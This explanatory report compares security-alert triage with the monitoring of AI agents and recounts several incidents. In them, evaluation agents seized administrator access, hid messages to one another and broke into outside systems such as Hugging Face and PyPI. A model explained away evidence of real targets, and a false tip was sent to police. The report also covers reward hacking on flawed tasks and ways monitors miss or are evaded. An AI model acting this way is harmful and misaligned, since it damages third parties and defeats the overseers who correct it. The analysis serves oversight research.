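| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | Alert for a known attack pattern | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
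| 5 July | Artifactory had gone down | Alert for an outage | Responders found that agents had administrator access and made repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory's accounts | Alert for a departure from normal | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

(The third column is partly inference, since OpenAI doesn't describe the rules behind its alerts.)

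The observation in May was in some ways the clearest of the four, because the internet access was forbidden and nobody needed a baseline to interpret it. But noticing something odd doesn't automatically create a ticket, and OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told.

### The port sweep of 27 June

Responders investigated an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to find out which ones answer. They correctly identified its source and also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue.

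OpenAI doesn't give the reviewers' reasons, but the alert would have looked much like a benign trigger, such as those outside testers set off at NCSA. In a test of hacking skill, attack signatures routinely fire on activity the testers want to see.

The explanation "It's the evaluation" identified who was sweeping the network, but the responders also needed to know whether the evaluation was allowed to reach those machines. A written specification, such as a list of the machines that an ExploitGym agent may contact, would have answered this. Software could then have raised an alert at the first connection to any other machine, however much attack-like activity the test normally produced.

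The responders also seem to have lacked some relevant facts. On the evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI says it discovered this on 5 July. A port sweep by agents that already control a shared server is much more serious than a port sweep alone. It's unclear whether the on-call staff knew that colleagues had seen the message board a month earlier.

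Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests alert fatigue. Staff opened the alert, investigated it and correctly identified its source. As with Target, there is no published count of the other alerts they handled that week. If evaluations had set off dozens of port-sweep alerts that spring, and staff had rightly let every run continue, the decision on 27 June would look like a single failure of a reasonable practice. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

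### A repair that lasted a day

The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The resulting alert was about an outage, and responders discovered the compromise while restoring the server. A quieter group of agents might have kept its administrator access for much longer. The NCSA break-in of November 2021 was also discovered only when the intruder became noisy.

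OpenAI took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked. It also reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

The old notes were text in files, while the new ones were in folder names. A rule written to find the old notes would have missed the new ones.

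OpenAI says that during the repairs, the message board and the significance of agents communicating "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had found it again in June, but that knowledge hadn't reached the people deciding whether it was safe to resume.

Without it, the problem looked like a flaw in a server. Fixing the flaw and revoking the passwords is a sensible way to remove a human intruder, but OpenAI then started new runs with the same model on the same kind of task. The agents that built the second message board came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that this kind of sharing had become more serious over one of the model's training runs because training had rewarded it.

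The messages also pointed to a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Someone who had read the board in June could have seen that agents were mostly asking for help with tasks they couldn't do. Removing those tasks would have been another way to reduce the pressure on agents to look elsewhere.

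A baseline might not have helped much by then. Agents had been leaving notes on Artifactory since mid-May, so a baseline built from June's traffic would have included the message board as normal activity.

### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, the two weeks in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

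The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If those agents had stayed within their test that day, there might have been no alert to investigate.

Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Five and a half hours is fast compared with most of the breaches described earlier, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

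On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face passwords and tokens among files the agents had saved, and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation and seen the name of OpenAI's server in its logs. Comparing the two sets of records linked the agents to the break-in. During its cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

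OpenAI says that the monitors it now runs on agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI tested them on an incident whose details it already knew, and it doesn't say how many false alarms they raise. A page also doesn't guarantee that staff will act on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, which was plenty of time, but staff let the run continue.

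The change to the default response may therefore matter more. Under OpenAI's new procedure, if the teams paged about a serious alert can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Whether this would have stopped the run in June depends on what counts as a false positive. The port sweep was real, and responders had an explanation for it. If staff may treat "it's only the evaluation" as conclusive, they would have made the same decision under the new rule.

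### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing its records, not through an alert. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found the incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access.

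In all of these runs, Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. A configuration mistake by Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which had built the exercises, left the internet open, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

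The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but nobody learned from the removal that an AI model had made it.

Anthropic had been checking some of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it monitored some high-risk ones, in a few cases as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. (Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were.)

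### The missing batch

After the July announcement, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic which models, dates and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. It also asked whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents, though there turned out to have been a fourth.

In its September assessment, Anthropic said it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. One included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

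The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the exercise impossible to complete. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. Eventually it found a machine belonging to an outside organization, stated that it believed the machine was part of the exercise, and used a password it found there to gain administrator access.

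The agent asked to stop eight times, which is unusual and could have been detected without any judgment about hacking. An alert for any run that continued after an attempt to abort would probably have led someone to look at this transcript in January.

The July search missed this run because the batch was not among the material searched, so no one had to judge it. Logs that never reach a SIEM cause the same problem.

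### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

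People couldn't have read all 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take about 767,000 hours, or roughly 380 people working full time for a year. Some would take far longer than five minutes, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours and two of the transcripts contain around 2,000 actions.

The base rate is even lower than in Axelsson's example. The four incidents involved seven runs, so if each run counts as one transcript, about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts contained a break-in. If Claude wrongly passed on one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, people would have to spend about 770 hours reading 9,200 false alarms. A large company could do that when investigating a serious matter, but not every day.

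The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but with so few cases, a search that misses half of all such incidents could still find all four by chance. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

The first stage also limits what the second can find. It works like a broad signature, and Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that didn't match it. If an agent sabotaged a colleague's code or altered its own test score without leaving a sign of internet access, its transcript would be among them. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May were on an internal server, so a search for public addresses could have missed those too, unless the transcripts mentioned a public address for another reason. The search supports the claim that Anthropic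 has had few other break-ins over the internet, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

A different first stage would select different cases. For example, searching for every failed attempt to abort a task would find the January run without relying on an internet address, but it might also flag many ordinary software faults.

### What did the models believe?

The July post reported what the models had done and said they had believed the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. On this reading, Claude had made an understandable mistake after Anthropic wrongly told it that there was no internet access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own conduct.

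The evidence was mainly the models' stated reasoning. When Mythos 5 prepared to publish its package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It kept repeating this explanation as contrary evidence accumulated. The repetition makes the explanation persuasive to someone reading the transcript from beginning to end.

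In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. Its staff had since run several experiments on the transcripts. In one, they showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time and without context, to other copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly said this about only 1%.

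Another experiment reran Mythos 5 many times from the moment before it committed to publishing the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. If the model had acted this way because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed what it did.

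An unambiguous message did change the model's behavior. When a line in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It doesn't claim that Mythos 5 was lying, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. This explanation also has weaknesses, since the model's answers to follow-up questions changed with the questions' wording, and other language models graded many of the results. But it is based on the model's behavior under different conditions as well as its statements.

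In the July post, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that the internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. When Anthropic staff later reran that moment, the same model stopped only about 5% of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded an unusually good outcome, and a single transcript can't show how an agent usually behaves.

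Both corrections parallel the study by Moosmann and colleagues, in which analysts usually judged alerts correctly but often gave the wrong cause. In July, Anthropic correctly identified three break-ins. If the cause had been only a misunderstanding, sealing the test environment and rewriting the instructions would have been enough, but a model that explains away evidence needs different training as well. Such a model could also mislead anyone who reads its transcript. Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, which flagged about 1% of its actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

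### Flags that people closed by mistake

The closest parallel to an analyst wrongly closing an alert comes from Anthropic's model training. Models train on tasks that software scores, and flaws in some tasks let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic's monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

Anthropic reported that by the spring of 2026 it was adding training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so models trained on the flawed tasks for longer than they should have.

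Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the break-ins. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while none of the ordinary models behaved as badly.

Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly closed or how long they spent on each. Alert fatigue could explain the growing backlog and the wrongly dismissed flags, but so could flaws that were hard to see. Anthropic's remedy, stricter criteria for dismissing a flag, should help in either case, but it will also make each review slower.

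### A setting that also turned off the record

Another Anthropic failure involved people's conversations with its models, not agents' actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses software filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters' blocking on platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested the models.

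The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so no reviewer received it. If only the blocking had been off, the flags would have kept arriving, and someone might have asked why these conversations were going ahead. Instead, reviewers saw an empty queue, just as they would have if there had been nothing to flag.

Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could search them later. It used a Claude model to check every human message in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, roughly 380 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

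That is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the exercises, because finding nothing in 30 transcripts would still be compatible with misuse in around 35 of the 380. Misuse would also have been hard to spot in the exercises, since testers are supposed to request dangerous information. The Risk Report concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired for such work. Responders at OpenAI faced the same difficulty in June, when a hacking test provided an innocent explanation for a real intrusion.

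### A false tip to the police

The search for break-ins didn't show how often Claude had done less serious things online. In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases after extending its review to evaluations in which models could use live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server, and others submitted real forms or got around fees for public data.

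In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. On 18 July it sent the city's police an invented tip about someone seen near the scene. The department's software marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The department says Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and has called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

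The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only enforced those instructions would therefore have raised no alert. Gaps like this are the usual weakness of a specification. Internet access wouldn't have been a useful warning sign either, because it was normal in this evaluation.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also says its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests. As with OpenAI's monitors, these were cases the company already knew about.

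### What companies' own reports can show

All of these accounts come mainly from the companies whose agents or systems were involved. They are good evidence that certain failures can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, even if it's unusual. They cover at least three of the five steps at which detection fails: nobody logged the contractors' flags, nothing flagged the Anthropic break-ins, and staff misjudged the port sweep.

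These incidents are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. In the figure of six runs in 141,006, the larger number counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the July post doesn't say how many actually had it. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be about one in 170. The missed batch also changes both numbers. The models were running without their usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something, so none of these rates would apply to an agent that books flights or fixes software.

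Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a developer that never looks through its transcripts will have nothing to report. Anthropic reported its incidents because it had searched for them, which it did because OpenAI had disclosed its own incidents. Companies also decide what is serious enough to publish. The Next Web notes that Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of its Risk Report, although the Claude model that reviewed the draft had judged it among the most informative about the models' conduct.

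First accounts deserve particular caution. Within six weeks of its July post, Anthropic had added an incident and withdrawn its explanation of the others. In August it also raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". All these corrections made the company look worse, which is some reason to trust its good faith. But they also suggest that first accounts tend to be too favorable to the companies that write them.

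The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a more basic doubt about Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. That claim is part of the company's case that its risks are low, yet it noticed none of the break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. (He also writes that Claude had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, which overstates what Anthropic reported, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring, but it is hard to judge whether that is enough from the incidents the company has found, because the doubt is about incidents it may have missed.

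Evidence from outside the AI companies helps most here. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own logs before OpenAI knew of it, and Philadelphia's police could confirm what they had received and when. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, reviewed the behavior of OpenAI's agents. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

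## Studies of people and automated monitors reviewing agent actions

Many people who review AI agents' actions are software developers who gave the agent its task and have other work to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asking what they check before, during and after a run. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, most had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

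### What developers check and what they skip

Much of the oversight took place before the agent acted. Developers listed things it must never delete, negotiated a plan with it, and cut large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. After it finished, they read the changed code and ran tests. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who looked at its reasoning mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

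How closely developers reviewed the result depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Most also relied on shortcuts, which the researchers sorted into four kinds:

| What the developer trusts | What goes unchecked | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | Whether the agent followed it | The agent departs from the plan halfway through |
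| Passing tests | The code itself | The tests don't cover the fault, or the agent wrote them |
| A quick look at summaries and file names | Most of the detail | The summary leaves out a harmful change |
| The agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar tool | Anything the developer can't judge | The developer reads the mistake and doesn't recognize it |

One developer in the study released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

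The study shows which shortcuts experienced developers use, but not how many errors get through, and the tasks it describes are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was still about 45 seconds in the winter of 2025–26. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Reading all the changes after a 45-minute run is a much bigger job than the reviews most of the 17 developers described.

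### How often people approve

By default, Claude Code has traditionally asked permission before running a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. The rate also excludes commands that users never saw, because a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of its requests to act, so they evidently pay attention to some questions. But many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another design rather than because it was dangerous.

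To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its software for judging an agent's actions without asking the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

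| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still let 11% through.

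The 13.6% catch rate may understate how well people do on their own projects. Testers in an artificial environment have little to lose and might reasonably assume that nothing there can do real damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default on several of its plans. Still, people could catch far more than one in seven and remain unreliable.

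The testers' role probably mattered too. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code, and each prompt interrupted them. In Bono's phishing trial, the analysts' whole task was to judge emails, and those who worked without the software's verdicts caught 83% of comparable planted attacks.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but it may also be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful people do. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point in the session, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

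It's also unclear from records of real use how well people oversee agents. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and the harm was graded by a model.

### Does experience make people more careful?

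As people gain experience with Claude Code, they individually approve fewer of its actions but interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who let the agent do more without asking also have more occasions to interrupt it.

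On Anthropic's API, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. More involvement would be preferable on complex tasks if they carry more risk, but these tasks have too many steps for people to approve each one. The classifications came from a Claude model, which had no access to any checks that customers carried out later.

### A model of the tired reviewer

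Asking people to approve more of an agent's actions could make the agent less safe if tired people catch fewer dangerous actions. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by coding agents, hand-labeled as safe (42), in need of approval (52), or so dangerous that software should block them (31).

To see whether reviewers would agree on such labels, Turan used three language-model personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement came to 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

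κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the average share of pairs of reviewers who give an action the same label, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often the group uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If reviewers used three labels equally often, *P*ₑ would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed about 68% of the time.

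No people took part in this test. Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so some of their disagreement came from the test's design. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The result shows that reasonable-sounding policies can conflict over the same command, but the test didn't measure how often real reviewers disagree.

Turan also measured how well a language model could choose which actions to send to a person. On these deliberately difficult cases, the model could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one.

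The fatigue itself is an assumption. In the simulation, a reviewer's reliability at the *n*th review is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews she can do before she tires. If *C* is 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches a fifth from the 65th onwards. Sending her all 125 actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending her 64% of the actions let through 42%, the best result for that reviewer.

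Under this formula, sending the reviewer more actions was bound to do harm eventually. The formula also determines the result of Turan's simulated attack, in which someone hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer gives her 44 to judge before the malicious one. This cuts her reliability to about 62%, so the attack succeeds roughly 40% of the time.

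Turan acknowledges that the curve needs a study with people. Anthropic's testers provide a rough check. They differed from Turan's reviewer mainly at the start, when they caught 17% of dangerous commands and Turan's reviewer caught 100%. If 17% is typical, fatigue explains only a small part of what people miss, and reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough unless people also examined the remaining ones more closely.

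### The case for fewer and deeper reviews

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. A reviewer needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing, and think critically about each decision. But people get less practice at work they hand to an agent, and approving a stream of routine requests encourages quick, automatic answers. As the agent becomes more reliable, the person becomes less prepared for its rare failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

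Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the next model on them, a tired reviewer's approval counts as much as an alert reviewer's. Training could then favor confident summaries and simple plans that reviewers can approve without much thought.

They argue more convincingly that current approval systems demand too much than that people's abilities decline. Their evidence for the decline comes largely from self-reports, older kinds of automation, and other uses of AI, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their evidence on coding agents includes Dhanorkar's interview study, which Passi co-wrote and which covers a single point in time. Researchers could test for a decline directly by planting errors in agents' work and comparing how many the same developers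 catch in their first month and their twelfth.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that evaluating documents from a search engine differs from authorizing actions within an agent's long plan, and they expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's data on interruptions slightly supports the view that users adapt, but it can't show whether experienced users catch dangerous actions more often.

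Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. They answer those who expect well-behaved models to make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated such models and that current rules still require people to oversee AI.

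They recommend that organizations treat expert attention as scarce by deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, letting software check whatever doesn't require judgment, and presenting related changes together. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and take breaks or change tasks. Organizations could also plant known errors, as some SOCs plant attacks, to find out when reviewers have stopped noticing them.

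Reviewing fewer actions helps only if the reviewer sees the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day and a developer has an hour for review. She can spend 12 seconds on each action, or six minutes on each of ten. If she chose ten at random and never made a mistake, she would catch 3.3% of the dangerous actions on average, fewer than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught by clicking through everything. Suppose she instead reviewed only the actions that software flagged. If the software wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, as auto mode did in an early test, she would have about one false alarm a day and plenty of time to check it, but she would not see the dangerous actions that the software missed.

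### Signatures for agents

The simplest signature for an agent is a banned command. Many coding agents let users list commands that the agent may never run, and others that it may run without asking. An agent can easily get around a list that matches words, even by accident. If the list bans a command that deletes a folder, the agent can still delete the folder by writing and running a short Python program that isn't on the list.

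Auto mode uses a language model to apply more than twenty written rules. According to Anthropic, the rules cover actions such as destroying data, switching off logging, searching for usable passwords, and sending internal data to outside services. The model judges what a command will do, so deleting a folder through a Python program should still count as deletion. These rules are signatures too, because someone has to think of a kind of misbehavior before writing a rule against it.

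Anthropic's monitor doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits within the project folder. A fast filter checks all other actions, and a slower second stage re-examines the ones it flags. Persuasive explanations can lead a monitor to fail to flag a harmful action, so Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's stated reasoning.

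| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes that it missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts that it missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for these actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test doesn't cover actions that nobody noticed.

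In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up some proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do so. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user meant, so it can't be decided by checking a list of commands.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it before and after the change on invented attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

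### Baselines for agents

A baseline for an agent would describe which tools it usually uses on a given kind of task, which files and machines it accesses, and in what order. Developers already use a crude version. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed became suspicious when a run lasted unusually long or took too many turns. One noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour, the agent started doing things the developer hadn't asked for.

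Software can apply the same idea to sequences. Suppose that after a failed login, agents on a certain task have asked the user for help in 80% of past runs, tried again in 19%, and searched the computer for other passwords in 1%. A common measure of how surprising a step is is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.3 for asking for help and 6.6 for searching for passwords. The software adds up these scores over a run and raises an alert when the total is unusually high for a run of that length.

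If the developer then installs a new model that searches for passwords in 20% of runs, and the software relearns its baseline from those runs, the same step scores only 2.3. The search is now normal but still unacceptable, and a written rule against it would still apply.

Turan's list of earlier work includes Trajectory Guard, a tool that looks for anomalies in agents' sequences of actions while the agents run. The most informative test of any such tool would train it on one model's transcripts and try it on the next model's, because organizations would have to use it that way. The test would also need to report false alarms both per run and per action.

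### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors agents that its staff use. Two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, read records of the agents' work after it is done. One reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads what came before, but it mostly runs on samples, such as a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common agent programs take actions. Because each exchange includes the earlier history, a sample this size still covers most long runs.

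The second monitor flags about 1% of the exchanges it checks. A further stage discards 95% of those flags as likely false positives or less concerning, leaving about five of every 10,000 exchanges. Software summarizes the most worrying of these, and researchers read around 50 runs a week across both monitors. They report anything serious to colleagues, who decide how much effort to spend investigating it.

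People can carefully read fifty runs a week, so this arrangement resembles what Mitchell and colleagues recommend. However, the discarded 95% can include real incidents. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computers. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through this process, probably because the later stage prioritized signs of more serious misbehavior. A suppression rule in a SOC can similarly hide a true alert.

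Anthropic tested this later stage by adding five transcripts from a simulated attack to a day's ordinary records, and four reached the end. Anthropic hadn't run the same test on flags from the other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking what the changes might cause them to miss.

Someone from METR, the independent evaluator, also spent three weeks trying to get past the monitors. The current version of the second monitor largely resisted about three quarters of the moderately difficult strategies, but it caught almost none of the attempts using the best strategy. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to find that strategy on its own. That is less reassuring than if the monitor could catch the attack, and the company concedes that the monitor's protection depends partly on secrecy.

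The second monitor also caught less bad behavior in long transcripts. On one set of difficult cases, it caught 87% of bad behavior, but only 63% when Anthropic put a long stretch of harmless text before the bad behavior, and 32% with harmless text on both sides. The test with text on both sides is less realistic, because in normal use the monitor reads a long transcript many times as it grows.

Anthropic doesn't say how long a flagged run typically waits before someone reads it. In April, this system also didn't cover most evaluations, where the break-ins Anthropic disclosed that summer took place. In August, Anthropic reported that it had added a real-time monitor to its test environments. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts is also meant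 to shorten the delay.

### How far the comparison with SOCs holds

The researchers who read Anthropic's 50 runs a week do much the same work as SOC analysts. A developer who clicks "approve", by contrast, knows what she asked the agent to do. Analysts at NCSA often lacked that kind of context when an undocumented scanner set off alerts. But the developer also wants the task finished, which gives her a reason not to look too closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, though that person would know less about the task.

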